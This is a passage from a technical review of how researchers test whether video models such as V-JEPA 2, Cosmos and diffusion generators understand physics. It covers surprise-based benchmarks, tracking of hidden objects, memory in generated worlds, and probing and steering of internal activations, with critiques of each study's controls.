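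### Can four weak encoders reach 93%?

The 93.3% on IntPhys 2 comes from combining the four encoders. If four classifiers were each right on 60% of the pairs and made their errors independently, all four would be wrong on 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, of the pairs, and at least one would be right on the other 97%. A rule that counted a pair as correct whenever any encoder was right would therefore produce a high score, but it would be useless in practice because nobody would know which encoder to believe.

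Internò and colleagues call their rule "OR", but the rule they describe is more reasonable than a literal OR. They put the encoders on a common scale, then for each pair of videos follow the encoder that shows the largest difference between the two. If each encoder responded strongly to a different quarter of the violations and performed at chance on the rest, each would score about 60% alone, and the combination could exceed 90%.

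The published figures are inconsistent, though. The four encoders' separate scores add up to 242%, or 242 right answers per 100 pairs. A majority vote, which requires at least three of the four to agree, reportedly scored 77.5%, and that accounts for at least 232.5 of the right answers. The remaining right answers, fewer than ten, could cover at most ten more pairs. There are therefore at most about 87 pairs in 100 on which any encoder is right, so no rule for choosing among the encoders could be right on 93.

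The numbers could be consistent if many two-against-two ties counted as successful majority votes, but the description of the rule doesn't allow for that. The results on 18 pairs of videos from brain studies are another reason for caution. The single encoders got between 9 and 11 pairs right, the majority vote got 10, and the combined rule got all 18. The combined rule could achieve a perfect score if confidence is an excellent guide to which encoder is right, but giving credit whenever any encoder was right would often produce the same score.

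A small coding error could turn the first rule into the second. The researchers subtract the possible video's roughness from the impossible one's, so a positive difference means a right answer. Choosing the encoder with the largest positive difference, instead of the largest difference of either sign, would count a pair as correct whenever at least one encoder was right. Nothing in the paper shows that this happened. Until someone reruns the combination to check, the single-encoder scores are the ones to use.

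### The case for V-JEPA

Garrido and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. Matched pairs prevent a model from succeeding by picking out unusual scenery, and the untrained networks reveal low-level biases that remain in the videos. Of the models they tested, only V-JEPA did significantly better than the untrained networks on all three benchmarks. Its performance also correlated with people's on the IntPhys tests where the violation happens behind a screen.

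The untrained networks are a weaker control than they seem. They haven't learned how natural video usually changes, so comparing V-JEPA with them can't rule out the objection that it has learned this and little more. A stronger baseline would be a trained network that could learn about appearance but not physics, and the image encoders come close to that. The resemblance to people's errors is also weak evidence, because any detector does worse when the signal is fainter.

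Violations behind a screen provide a better reply to the objection that the model is responding only to low-level statistics. If a ball rolls behind a screen and the screen then comes down to reveal an empty table, no patch of the picture changes abruptly, and only a comparison between frames some distance apart shows that anything is wrong. V-JEPA still matched or beat people on IntPhys, though both did worse on such videos. The comparison with VideoMAEv2 also counts against the objection. That model also learned from natural video and had to learn how small parts of the picture change in order to predict pixels, yet it scored close to chance. If low-level statistics were enough to pass these tests, it should arguably have done better, unless errors on irrelevant detail obscured the useful ones.

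So V-JEPA probably doesn't react only to abrupt changes in the picture. To succeed with hidden objects in simple scenes, it has to relate earlier frames to later ones. But a model can do that by learning that footage with a ball in it usually continues to have one, without expecting a particular ball to land on a particular platform. V-JEPA 2's errors in the crossed test showed no sign of that more specific expectation.

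### What a credible surprise test needs

None of the four studies uses every useful control, and some controls matter only for certain claims. To call a model's prediction error physical surprise, a researcher should be able to show most of the following.

- **Crossed outcomes.** Each outcome is possible in one setting and impossible in another, and the researcher reports the settings separately. V-JEPA 2's errors on the falling ball would have looked like noise in an average.
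- **Violations out of sight.** Some of the impossible events happen behind a screen, so that no two neighbouring frames look wrong together.
- **Harmless changes of the same size.** Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Test*, provide a good design for video generators. They place a box at four equally spaced positions near the edge of a table, and only the middle step takes it past the point where it falls. A model that has learned about balance should change its prediction at that step and not at the other two. For surprise scores, the equivalent is a new colour, a mirror image or a small shift in position that leaves the physics alone.
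- **Baselines without physics.** These include untrained networks, frozen frames and an image encoder with a simple measure of irregularity. If one of them matches the video model, the benchmark can't support a claim about physics.
- **The location of the error.** The score should rise where and when the violation becomes visible. The whole-picture score belongs beside the local one, because either can mislead.
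- **An explanation that removes the surprise.** A model's extra error should shrink when the start of the video shows how the trick works, as infants' extra looking did in the experiment with the two tall rabbits.
- **Settings fixed in advance.** V-JEPA's 66% on GRASP came from using the best context length for each principle. *Time-JEPA* gives the original V-JEPA 50.7% on GRASP under a single fixed setting, with two frames of context and 14 to predict. Two frames are very few for judging motion, so the lower figure may be too harsh, but the gap between the two is as large as most of the effects that researchers want to explain.
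- **A threshold tested on new scenes.** This applies to any claim about single videos. The researcher sets the threshold on one group of scenes, applies it unchanged to others, and gives false alarms and misses for each kind of scene.

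## Does a model keep track of an object it cannot see?

A model can detect that a ball has vanished without having tracked it behind the screen. A harder test is to ask about the ball while it is still hidden, because the model can't copy the answer from the current frame.

Even a simple problem becomes hard for a video model when part of the state is out of view. In *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning* (2026), video models had to predict how the coloured stickers on a cube move when only 12 were visible. Their predictions improved greatly when the frames between moves showed the whole cube. Much smaller networks, with about 2.8 million parameters, learned the version with hidden stickers accurately when they received the 12 colours as a list instead of a picture, so the puzzle itself was easy and the difficulty came from keeping track of it through video.

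### A scene with two futures

In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) looked at what V-JEPA 2 predicts for a place it cannot see. They rendered scenes of a ball rolling in a straight line at constant speed, some with other shapes moving elsewhere. Each scene has two versions, one in which the ball keeps rolling and one in which it vanishes at a chosen moment. The versions are identical except along the ball's path.

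From that moment on, the researchers withheld the strip of the picture along the path and gave the encoder everything else. The predictor then estimated the representation of the missing strip. The encoder also processed each full version, which produced two references, one with a ball and one without. Xie and Alanwar checked which reference the prediction was closer to at the spot where the ball should be, once for every two frames (0.27 seconds). They did this for 60 scenes, without training either network further, and counted how often the version with the ball was closer. They also calculated a signed distance:

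e = (‖ẑ − z_absent‖₁ − ‖ẑ − z_present‖₁) / ‖z_present − z_absent‖₁

Here ẑ is the prediction, and z_present and z_absent are the two references. A positive e means the prediction is closer to the version with the ball, and zero means it is equally far from both. The numerator is the D of an ordinary surprise test, measured only in the hidden strip.

A prediction might resemble a ball for reasons unrelated to memory, so the researchers repeated the test on scenes where no ball ever appeared. They also calculated what a model would score if it just repeated its last view of the same part of the picture. The table shows the share of scenes read as containing the ball, for the middle-sized of the three V-JEPA 2 models.

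| Time since the ball was last visible | 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 1.07 s | 2.93 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 92% | 0% | 18% | 3% | 0% |
| Same test, no ball ever shown | 30% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Moving ball, repeating the last view | 98% | 100% | 92% | 58% | 8% |
| Stationary ball | 100% | 83% | 63% | 52% | 25% |
| Same test, no ball ever shown | 67% | 23% | 7% | 0% | 2% |
| Stationary ball, repeating the last view | 92% | 80% | 98% | 98% | 100% |

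The moving ball disappears from the prediction after a single step. Over the same step, the smallest version's score fell from 58% to 0% and the largest version's from 98% to 17%. A stationary ball needs no extrapolation, and the middle version kept it in 41% of scenes on average from 0.53 seconds onwards, but the other two did so in only 16% and 13%. Repeating the last view would have scored 97–98%. The high scores at 0 seconds are weaker evidence of tracking than they seem, because the predictor often produced something closer to a ball even when there had never been one.

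In another test, an opaque box closed over the ball, then moved or stayed put, and later opened. After half a second, the prediction for the inside of the box contained the ball in 5% of scenes. This share never exceeded 17% at longer delays, and it fell to zero when the box moved.

Having seen the ball moved the model's prediction towards it, though not past the midpoint. At 0.27 seconds, e averaged −0.030 in scenes that had contained a moving ball and −0.094 in scenes that had not, and this difference lasted for the full 3.5 seconds of the test. Whether such a model passes depends on the scoring rule. In a four-video set like those in IntPhys, it would get the pair without a ball right and the pair with a ball wrong, for an accuracy of 50%. It would pass if researchers added up the scores within the set, as Riochet and colleagues did. A robot using the model to check a particular spot for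 a hidden ball would still miss it.

### Where the information goes

A probe trained on the encoder's output detected even the smallest visible balls every time. After a box had closed over a ball, a probe on the encoder's representation of the box detected whether a ball was inside with 91–100% accuracy for 3.5 seconds. But when Xie and Alanwar applied a probe trained on the encoder's output to the predictor's estimate of the box's interior, it detected the ball in 2% of scenes after half a second and in none after that.

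The encoder's success is weak evidence of memory, because the encoder processes about four seconds of video at once, so its representation of the closed box can draw directly on the frames where the ball was going in. A new probe trained on the predictor's output also distinguished scenes that had contained a ball from scenes that had not, with at least 99% accuracy. The predictor's output therefore reflects what happened earlier, but it doesn't represent a ball at the hidden spot the way the encoder would represent a visible one.

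One possible cause is that V-JEPA's training masks leave the area around each hidden block visible in every frame, so the predictor can often fill the gap by extending what is next to it at that moment. To test how much the predictor uses information from other times, the researchers made the ball visible again in the last four frames. Only the prediction for the step immediately before those frames changed, from 0% to 15%.

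The main test leaves most of the picture visible, whereas V-JEPA's training hides about 90% of it. When Xie and Alanwar removed a block from every frame and also 90% of the remaining picture, the middle version of V-JEPA 2 kept a moving ball in 87–100% of scenes for 1.1 seconds. (In scenes without a ball, the figure was 2% after the first step.) The other two versions did not show this improvement. For at least one version, then, the loss within 0.3 seconds happened partly because the task was unfamiliar. Xie and Alanwar did not test V-JEPA 2-AC, the version for robots.

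### Do other kinds of prediction do better?

VideoMAE, which predicts pixels, did worse. Its large version reconstructed the biggest ball for about 0.3 seconds, and the smaller versions did not reach that.

Cosmos predicts codes one after another and has no access to later frames, so the researchers measured how much more log probability it gave to the codes for a ball in the opening box than to the codes for an empty box. They then subtracted the same difference for a ball that had rolled out of the frame just as the box closed. For a stationary box, the result favoured the ball by 20.7 nats (units of log probability) after 1.07 seconds and by 18.7 after 2.13 seconds. For a moving box, the results were −2.7 and −10.3.

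Cosmos apparently predicted that a ball would appear somewhere but did not tie it to the moving box. The moving box also gave a result of about 20 nats when compared with a box that had never held a ball. That comparison alone would suggest memory, but a ball that had left the scene had much the same effect. These results come from 30 scenes at a lower resolution than Cosmos was trained on, so they don't establish how well next-token models keep track of hidden objects in general.

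### Can training add permanence?

Xie and Alanwar next trained the smallest version of V-JEPA 2 for another 16,000 steps on natural video with the usual masks. The model then kept track of a hidden moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds, but still lost track of most stationary balls. When they mixed in some container scenes and masks running from partway through a clip to its end, the model kept track of stationary balls but treated moving ones as if they had stopped. After 0.8 seconds, its prediction in 82% of scenes was closest to a ball resting where it was last visible.

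Predicting representations therefore doesn't prevent a model from keeping track of hidden objects. It's less clear what does prevent it, since the first of these runs used a type of mask that V-JEPA 2 had already trained on. Xie and Alanwar changed several other things, including the videos, and did not isolate which change was responsible.

Much shorter training had a larger effect on predictions about containers. The researchers trained only the predictor, for 3,000 steps, on rendered scenes in which a ball enters a box that later opens. The share of scenes in which it predicted the ball inside the box rose from at most 17% to 100%, while it still predicted a ball in at most 2% of boxes that had never held one. The test used the same renderer as the training, but the score was still 85–97% when natural video replaced the background.

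The same training raised the model's accuracy on IntPhys from 84.2% to 93.3%. Other training raised it as much, so the gain is not good evidence that IntPhys measures object permanence. Xie and Alanwar trained three more predictors on similar scenes, without specifically hiding the inside of the opened box. Objects moved normally in one set of scenes, and nothing moved in another. In the third, every object jumped to a random place in each frame, so the only persistence to learn was that of the background.

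| Extra training | IntPhys | Hidden moving ball kept at 1.07 s | Ball in a closed box kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 3% | 0–17% |
| Containers | 93.3% | Not reported | 100% |
| Objects move normally | 94.3% | 88% | 0–30% |
| Nothing moves | 93.8% | 18% | 0–30% |
| Objects jump at random | 88.7% | 58% | 0–30% |

Training with containers raised the IntPhys score no more than training with ordinary moving objects. The predictor trained without any motion scored as well on IntPhys as the one trained with motion, although it lost track of most moving balls. Even training with randomly jumping objects raised the score by 4.5 points, nearly half of the full gain. At least some of the improvement must therefore come from familiarity with simple rendered scenes.

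A model trained on real hands showed the opposite pattern. It learned to tell a hand that had closed over a coin from one whose coin had been taken away beforehand, though the test had only about a dozen events. Its IntPhys score fell to around 30%, well below chance.

So a model can score high on IntPhys even if it loses track of a hidden ball almost at once, and it can gain an expectation about hidden objects while its score falls sharply. This is partly because Xie and Alanwar gave the model two frames of context, so once a ball had been behind a screen for two frames, the model had no record of it. They also found that the ranking of the three extra predictors changed with the scoring rule, and their version of Garrido and colleagues' rule did not reproduce the published scores. On IntPhys 2, the container training made no difference.

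The paper's own test has a similar weakness. Training on randomly jumping objects raised the score for a hidden moving ball from 3% to 58%, so familiarity with the renderer can improve that result too. A test on real footage of objects going out of sight would be more convincing.

### Hidden objects in generated video

Video generators have to show what happened to a hidden object, which makes their failures easy to see. For *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 150 programs that render scenes about object permanence and solidity, such as three balls rolling into a tunnel. The generator receives the first half of a clip and must produce the second half, which contains the key event. The researchers fine-tuned NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Nano on 1.5 million of these clips. Twenty people then compared its videos with those of 13 other generators, without knowing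 which model had made each video.

The fine-tuned model came third, with a rating of 1,680 on the Elo scale used in chess. Two commercial models, Wan 3.0 Prime and MiniMax H3, tied for first at 1,724. The next-best model among those that continue a clip from its last frame was Grok Imagine, at 1,457. At that gap, the fine-tuned model would be expected to win about 78% of direct comparisons with Grok Imagine. Fine-tuning seems to have helped more with hidden objects than with contact. The model ranked first when a moving screen covered a group of objects and third when objects were in containers, but eighth in collisions.

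These rankings show which videos people preferred, not how often each model was right. Raters judged realism and agreement with the prompt as well as object permanence, and each model took part in only 50 to 52 comparisons. The test clips were new, but they came from the same 150 programs as the training clips, and the comparison did not include Cosmos3-Nano before fine-tuning. Some of the other models repaint the clip they are given, so they can hardly show what comes after it.

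In one scene, a ball sits under the front cup of three identical cups on a turntable, which then makes half a turn and carries the ball to the back. Seedance 2.5 showed the rotation correctly but then lifted the cup now at the front. The fine-tuned model lifted the correct cup, at the back. In the scene with three balls and a tunnel, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 produced a fourth ball.

In *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?*, Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari (2026) measured how often video models correctly continue a process while it is out of view. For example, one prompt asks for an air mattress to deflate while the light goes off and comes back on. The video succeeds if the mattress has deflated further while the light was off and nothing else has gone wrong. They counted only videos in which the process had started and the model had hidden it as requested.

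No model succeeded more than 9% of the time. Google's Veo 3 scored 8.7% and OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro 8.1%, while Genie 3 and the three other models whose camera a user can steer scored zero. The steerable models mostly froze the scene while the camera was turned away. Averaged across Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro, the process moved forward in 85% of videos when it stayed visible and in 17% when it did not. These two models could evidently depict a process such as a mattress deflating, but they often failed to continue it while it was out of view.

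*World Observer* (2026) criticizes tests of this kind for relying on an AI model to judge whether an object's return looks natural, because such a judge cannot verify where the object should be. This criticism is fair for moving objects, but it is less of a problem for a mattress that should have got flatter. In Ma and colleagues' test, the AI judge agreed with individual people 80% of the time about whether a process had advanced, slightly more often than the people agreed with each other.

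### How long does a generated world last?

In late 2024, a player of Oasis, an AI-generated imitation of Minecraft, could erase the landscape by looking up at the sky. According to Willison's *Genie 2*, the model lost track of where the player had been and generated a new world. In August 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Genie 3's visual memory lasted up to one minute.

Measuring such memory is harder than comparing a place before and after a player leaves it. If the camera barely moves, the two views will match even if the model remembers nothing. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *R2M-Bench*, correct for this with other frames from the same video:

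memory ratio = (R − B) / (N − B)

The ratio is (R − B) / (N − B), where R is the similarity between the first visit and the return, B is the similarity between two frames equally far apart in time that do not show a return, and N is the similarity between neighbouring frames. A nearly static video with R = 0.95, B = 0.94 and N = 0.99 would have a ratio of 0.2. A video with more movement and values of 0.75, 0.45 and 0.95 would have a ratio of 0.6, despite its lower raw similarity. Of the seven models tested, DreamX-World-Memo did best, but it comes from the same team as the benchmark. Even the strongest models did worse on longer round trips.

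Models also do worse when the camera returns repeatedly than when it returns once. *WorldMemBench* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models by having them turn the camera away and back three times in videos of roughly 20 to 35 seconds. Between the first and third return, the average score for preserving people's identity fell by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score for objects' appearance fell by 0.23. Part of the decline came from the camera pointing in slightly the wrong direction, but memory for the surroundings also declined on returns that met the benchmark's criteria for camera position. Early errors also carry forward, as in any rollout.

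HY-WorldPlay had the best memory for static content in that study but one of the worst scores, 0.29, for events that continue out of view. The low score came mainly from events that never started, which score zero. HY-WorldPlay started only 19 of the 60 events, and on those it must have answered about 93% of the questions correctly. Its results are therefore weak evidence that remembering a scene conflicts with updating it.

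LingBot-World's high score for events in WorldMemBench, 0.81, also needs careful interpretation, because Ma and colleagues found that a hidden process advanced in only 3% of its videos. In *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), LingBot-World followed camera instructions less accurately than any other steerable model, and only about 6% of its videos showed the main object leaving the view and returning in a form that could be judged. WorldMemBench checks that an event starts, but its score for events does not require the camera to have turned away, so LingBot-World may have scored well by keeping the event in view.

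Lu and colleagues tested 23 video generators with scenes such as a cat jumping onto a bed while the camera looks elsewhere. They conclude that current models resume an event from the point at which the camera turned away, so the cat is still on the floor when the camera returns. The models had more trouble with objects that changed in place, for example by folding or tipping over, than with objects that moved somewhere else. Larger models were not reliably better.

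Their scores support the main conclusion less clearly than their examples do. Only 2,073 of the 9,600 videos contained an absence and a return that could be judged. On those, 14 of the 23 models scored higher for the object's state after its return than for its visible state across all their videos. A low score after a return could therefore reflect a general difficulty with depicting the event. The result doesn't show that looking away helps, because the two scores cover different videos. Ma and colleagues' comparison of visible and hidden versions of a process is better evidence of a problem specific to hidden state.

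Some forgetting may also come from the software that runs a model. Lin (2026), in *Persistent Computational State*, argues that this software often discards the model's internal state between requests, as if it could always be recomputed. On this view, benchmarks such as Lu and colleagues' and *MBench* (2026), which also found that models struggle with changes out of view, partly measure the effects of the software rather than the model's own abilities. Zhou and colleagues showed that access to the past can matter by running the same version of LingBot-World with different parts of its history available. Its score for preserving people's identity was 0.53 with the full history, 0.39 with only recent frames, and 0.55 with recent frames plus older ones that showed the same view.

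## Is physical knowledge inside the network, and does the network use it?

When a box closes over a ball, V-JEPA 2's encoder keeps information about the ball, but its predictor fails to predict the ball from that information. A network can evidently contain a physical fact and still produce output that doesn't reflect it, so poor predictions don't settle what the network has learned. Researchers examine the network's internal states with probes, and with interventions that change those states to test whether the output changes too.

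### How a probe works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a network represents the speed of a rolling ball. They render a few hundred clips of balls with known speeds, run them through the frozen network and record the activity at one layer. Averaging that activity over the clip leaves a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, h. The researchers then fit a simple formula:

estimated speed = w · h + b

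Only the weights w and the constant b change during fitting. The researchers then test the formula on clips left out of the fitting. For a quantity such as speed, they usually report R², which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for estimates no better than always guessing the average. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a clip is physically possible, they report the share of correct answers.

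A high score shows that the information is easy to read from that layer, but not that the network uses it. The researchers fit the weights w separately, and the network doesn't use these weights in its own computation.

In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) probed six video models on IntPhys 2. They kept all four clips of each scene in either the training set or the test set, so no probe was trained on a scene used to test it. A scene counted as correct only if the probe rated both possible clips above both impossible ones, which would happen by chance one time in six (17%). They also compared the linear probe with a stronger "attentive" probe, a small network that can weigh different places and moments separately. For four of the models, the table gives the share of the 51 held-out scenes that were correct.

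| Model | Linear probe | Attentive probe | Attentive, frames shuffled | Attentive, one frame repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 41% | 78% | 55% | 18% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 35% | 61% | 61% | 16% |
| VideoMAE | 35% | 76% | 53% | 18% |
| LTX-Video (diffusion) | 49% | 43% | 18% | 8% |

These figures come from a single training run. V-JEPA 2's average over three runs was lower, at 66%.

Repeating one frame brought every model's score down to about chance or below, so the probes weren't relying on the appearance of a single frame. Shuffling the frames lowered the three encoders' scores much less, and didn't lower V-JEPA 2.1's at all. Some of this robustness may be legitimate, since a brick across the path and a ball beyond it are incompatible in any frame order. But a probe that does equally well on shuffled frames can't be depending on how the ball moved. LTX-Video had the lowest attentive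 score, but was the only one of the four models whose score depended entirely on the order of events.

A strong probe may also learn to detect impossible events itself, rather than rely on information the network has computed. An attentive probe can compare the beginning of a clip with its end, and this one had 604 labelled clips from which to learn what makes a clip impossible. When Punzo and colleagues retrained it on random labels, its scores fell to between 8% and 20%. That rules out a leak between training and test clips, but it doesn't show that the rule came from the network, because random labels contain no rule that either the probe or the network could apply to a new scene. Control tasks generally serve the same purpose, and *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) cites work by Hewitt and Liang for the warning that a probe can learn the structure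 it seems to find. A more informative baseline is the same probe trained on the network's input. Any improvement when the probe is trained on a deeper layer instead must come from the network.

### Running a diffusion model backwards

Diffusion models are awkward to probe because they start from noise, and a real clip doesn't come with the noise that would have produced it. Esmati and colleagues recovered an approximate starting point by running the generator in reverse. They compressed a real clip and then took 100 small steps towards noise:

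Z(t − Δt) = Z(t) − Δt · v(Z(t), t)

Z is the compressed clip, t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (clean video), and v is the direction the network would normally move the clip to remove noise. Reversing a step exactly would require v at the earlier point, which isn't yet known. The approximation is good enough that running the generator forwards again gives back the original clip with minor flaws.

Halfway along this path, Esmati and colleagues trained a linear probe on each layer to judge whether single clips from IntPhys and InfLevel were physically plausible. Averaged over all layers, the probes scored 81.27% for the generator WAN-1.3B and 71.36% for V-JEPA 2 ViT-L, a mid-sized encoder. V-JEPA 2's early layers carry little of this information, which lowers its average. The comparison therefore shows that plausibility can be read from more of WAN's layers, but not that WAN's best layer beats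 V-JEPA 2's.

Probes on the compressed input scored 50%. This is the right baseline, and it shows that the generator makes plausibility much easier for a probe to detect. But the compressed clip must already contain the violation, because a decoder can reconstruct the video from it.

On IntPhys 2, every model in the study scored between 55% and 68%, and the generators did about as well as the encoders. Hristov and colleagues' probes on V-JEPA 2 reached about 58%. Punzo and colleagues' results with linear probes agree. LTX-Video matched the best encoders, and the encoders pulled ahead only with more powerful probes. So whether diffusion models seem to encode more physics than V-JEPA depends largely on the choice of probe.

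### Speed, gravity and mass

Esmati and colleagues also read quantities from clips of a ball flying along a curve. R² for the ball's initial position was at least 0.99 in all three generators they tested. For its initial velocity, R² was 0.88 in WAN and about 0.99 in the other two. Their dataset also lists mass, but they report no result for it.

*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues, 2026) tested more quantities in three larger generators, with 200 rendered clips for each kind of scene. It added noise to each clip in a single step and averaged the network's activity over only the small area around the ball, 1–2% of the picture. R² for a rolling ball's speed was 0.98 in Wan 2.1 and CogVideoX-1.5 and 0.91 in Open-Sora 2.0.

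Gravity is a harder case because its strength varied from clip to clip and no single frame shows it. Probes of the three models predicted it with an R² of 0.92, 0.90 and 0.61, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for the same probe on the input. When the activations were averaged over the whole picture instead of read at the ball, Wan's R² fell from 0.92 to 0.13. The network therefore combines information from several frames and stores the result where the ball is, though the probe needs the ball's position from the simulator to find it.

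Probes could also predict mass, with R² of at least 0.90, but heavier balls in these scenes were always larger, so a probe could get that score from size alone. Neither study tests whether a generator distinguishes a steel ball from a painted wooden one of the same size.

Kneifl and colleagues checked whether the probes had merely learned the scenery by testing them on new scenes, with a different floor, a can in place of the ball, a new camera angle or more balls. Most of the estimates were on the wrong scale. After the researchers corrected the scale and offset using ten clips from the new scene, the median R² was 0.88 for Wan and 0.91 for CogVideoX, but only 0.30 for Open-Sora, which had scored well on familiar scenes.

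### Where the information appears

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained probes on every layer of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2 using IntPhys clips. In V-JEPA 2, probe accuracy was near chance in the early layers, jumped to 85–95% about a third of the way through the network, peaked in the middle third, and then declined. The largest VideoMAEv2 model showed a similar rise, but the smaller ones did not reliably show it.

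Joseph and colleagues call the region where the jump occurs the "Physics Emergence Zone". They checked other tasks to see whether everything becomes readable at that depth. Telling shuffled clips from normal ones showed a similar jump, but counting objects and recognising images or actions did not. The zone may therefore be where the network starts to relate events over time, which would make physical plausibility, among other things, readable.

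For rolling balls, speed and acceleration were readable from the first layers, perhaps because the amount of change between frames roughly indicates them. Direction of motion became reliably readable only at the jump. Yet the part of the network's activity that encodes direction overlapped with the part that encodes plausibility no more than expected by chance. Joseph and colleagues take this as evidence against an internal physics engine, in which the same few variables would serve every task. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because many IntPhys violations, such as an object vanishing or changing shape, can be detected without knowing which way the object was heading.

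In diffusion models, Esmati and colleagues could best read physical plausibility from the middle and later layers, while Kneifl and colleagues could read speed and direction from the first few layers onwards. Which layers hold readable physical information therefore depends on the property being probed.

### How a model can break a law it encodes

The probes above use real or simulated clips that already contain the ball's path. Recognising a correct path through noise is easier than choosing one from pure noise, so a generator might do the first well and the second badly.

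*Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how a small version of Wan gets a ball's position wrong when prompted for a basketball that falls onto a wooden floor and bounces. During the first five of 50 denoising steps, the network represents several possible positions for the ball in each frame and narrows them to one. In one failed video, the leading candidate in a late frame at step two was correctly low in the picture, but the ball's position in an earlier frame was already settling higher up. The network's attention mechanism, which controls how much each part of the video influences the others, favours similar positions across frames. At step three, a higher candidate overtook the correct one in the late frame, and the ball ended up hanging in the air.

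Weakening this preference in the early steps raised the model's score for physical common sense on the VideoPhy benchmark from 29% to 40%. This supports the explanation, although rewriting the prompts in more detail raised the score to 44%.

The same study has an example of information that is readable but unused. Li and colleagues sorted the network's attention heads, the units that carry out this mechanism, by how clearly they traced the ball's path and how much they seemed to contribute to the output. Two groups traced the path, and a probe would have found it in both. Switching off one group made the motion collapse, but switching off the other only shifted the path slightly at the start.

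### Damaging the network

Esmati and colleagues added random noise to the activity of one layer of a generator at a time, throughout generation, and compared the resulting video with an undisturbed one. In WAN, noise in the early layers changed the video most, especially in the third to fifth, although plausibility was most readable around layer 22 of 30. They suggest that the network establishes physical structure in its early layers and makes it easy to read in later ones.

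A more mundane explanation is that noise in an early layer passes through all the later ones and spoils more of the video. The measurement can't separate the two explanations, because Esmati and colleagues scored each new video by running it backwards and applying their own plausibility probes, which might respond to blur or distortion as readily as to a violation of physics. Human raters or an object tracker would have been more independent. The researchers acknowledge that the score may inherit the probes' biases and describe their results as mainly correlational.

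Joseph and colleagues damaged V-JEPA 2 more selectively. Within the emergence zone, they blocked attention between time steps up to three apart. The model divides a clip into eight steps, so the block covered 44 of the 64 possible pairs. Accuracy on IntPhys fell from 78.3% to 51.9%, while accuracy on still images fell only from 33.7% to 30.3%. The contrast suggests that judging plausibility requires comparing moments, as one would expect. When they blocked only neighbouring steps, IntPhys accuracy was still 76.4%. These scores also came from probes, so the experiment shows what the encoder needs in order to make plausibility readable, but not whether V-JEPA 2's predictor uses that information.

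### Pushing the network in a chosen direction

A more precise intervention changes one piece of information inside the network and leaves the rest unchanged. A probe's weights w point in the direction that raises its estimate fastest, so researchers can add a multiple of w to the network's activity and observe the effect.

In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) used a linear probe at layer 5 of a small VideoMAE to tell possible from impossible IntPhys clips, with about 70% accuracy. Adding the probe's direction to the activity at that layer raised the estimated probability that a clip was impossible to 100%, and subtracting it lowered the probability to zero. The paper concludes that physical reasoning in VideoMAE is "directly steerable".

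The same probe judged the result, and this makes the outcome a matter of arithmetic. If α is the strength of the push and ‖w‖ the length of w, then

w · (h + αw/‖w‖) + b = (w · h + b) + α‖w‖

The probe's score must rise by α‖w‖, regardless of how the network would respond to the push. A probe trained on random labels would pass this test too. Alam also found that pushes at layers 6 to 11 had no effect, and inferred that the relevant representation is localised at layer 5 and earlier. But the network computes layer 5 before layer 6, so a later push could not have changed the measurement. The experiment confirms that Alam's code works, but doesn't show whether VideoMAE uses the information. Decoding the altered states into video, which Alam proposes as a next step, would test this.

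Joseph and colleagues used a better test when they pushed V-JEPA 2's internal representation toward a different direction of motion. They built the push from one set of clips and tested it with a separate probe trained on other clips. Without a push, that probe's reading was on average 83° from the target direction. A push built from 20 successive probes reduced this to 12°, whereas one built from five or fewer left it above 50°. The encoder therefore stores direction in many overlapping ways, and the push changed more than the readings of the probes used to build it. However, the separate probe read the same layer that the researchers had altered, and they didn't check whether V-JEPA 2 then predicted a ball in a different place.

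Kneifl and colleagues did check the output. They found 52 random starting points from which each generator made a ball roll left, and pushed one layer towards "right" during the first quarter of the denoising steps. An ordinary object detector then tracked the ball in the finished videos. For comparison, they reversed the push and, separately, prompted for a ball rolling right.

| | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
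|---|---|---|---|
| Ball rolls right after a rightward push | 45% | 35% | 31% |
| Ball rolls right after a prompt asking for it | 30% | 1.7% | 4% |
| Ball rolls right after a leftward push | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ball still clearly rolls left after a leftward push | 77% | 50% | 33% |

This is the best evidence in this group of studies that a physical fact represented inside the network drives the output. The tracker doesn't use the probe, and only the rightward push made balls roll right. The last row shows that pushes of this size often spoil the motion. A leftward push should have changed nothing, but in Open-Sora it left only a third of the balls clearly rolling left.

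It's also uncertain what the push changed. Kneifl and colleagues used a separate direction for every position in every frame. In the clips used to train the probe, a ball that rolls right is further to the right in the late frames, so the push may work partly by marking where the ball should be at each moment. When they averaged these directions into one for all positions, the video broke down before the ball turned round. They suspect that averaging dilutes the signal, since the ball occupies only a few positions. Nobody has shown that these generators have a single internal representation of "rightward" that the rest of the network uses. Kneifl and colleagues could not steer speed, gravity or mass.

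### When a push fails

If shifting a network's activations fails to change its prediction correctly, that doesn't prove the network ignores the fact the shift was meant to change. Brodjian and colleagues trained small networks on worlds simple enough to simulate exactly, so they could make the same change in the network and the simulator and compare the results. In one of these worlds, two discs drift across a plane and the network sees only one row of pixels per frame. Probes could read the discs' positions from the network, but shifting its activations along the probes' directions did not move the discs correctly.

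The researchers then trained a map in the opposite direction, from the simulator's state to the network's activity. Overwriting a layer with the map's output did move the discs. The researchers think the network shifts its recent frames and refines a picture of the next one, without ever forming a single abstract record of where the discs are. How well the probes could read a state did not predict how well the researchers could edit it.

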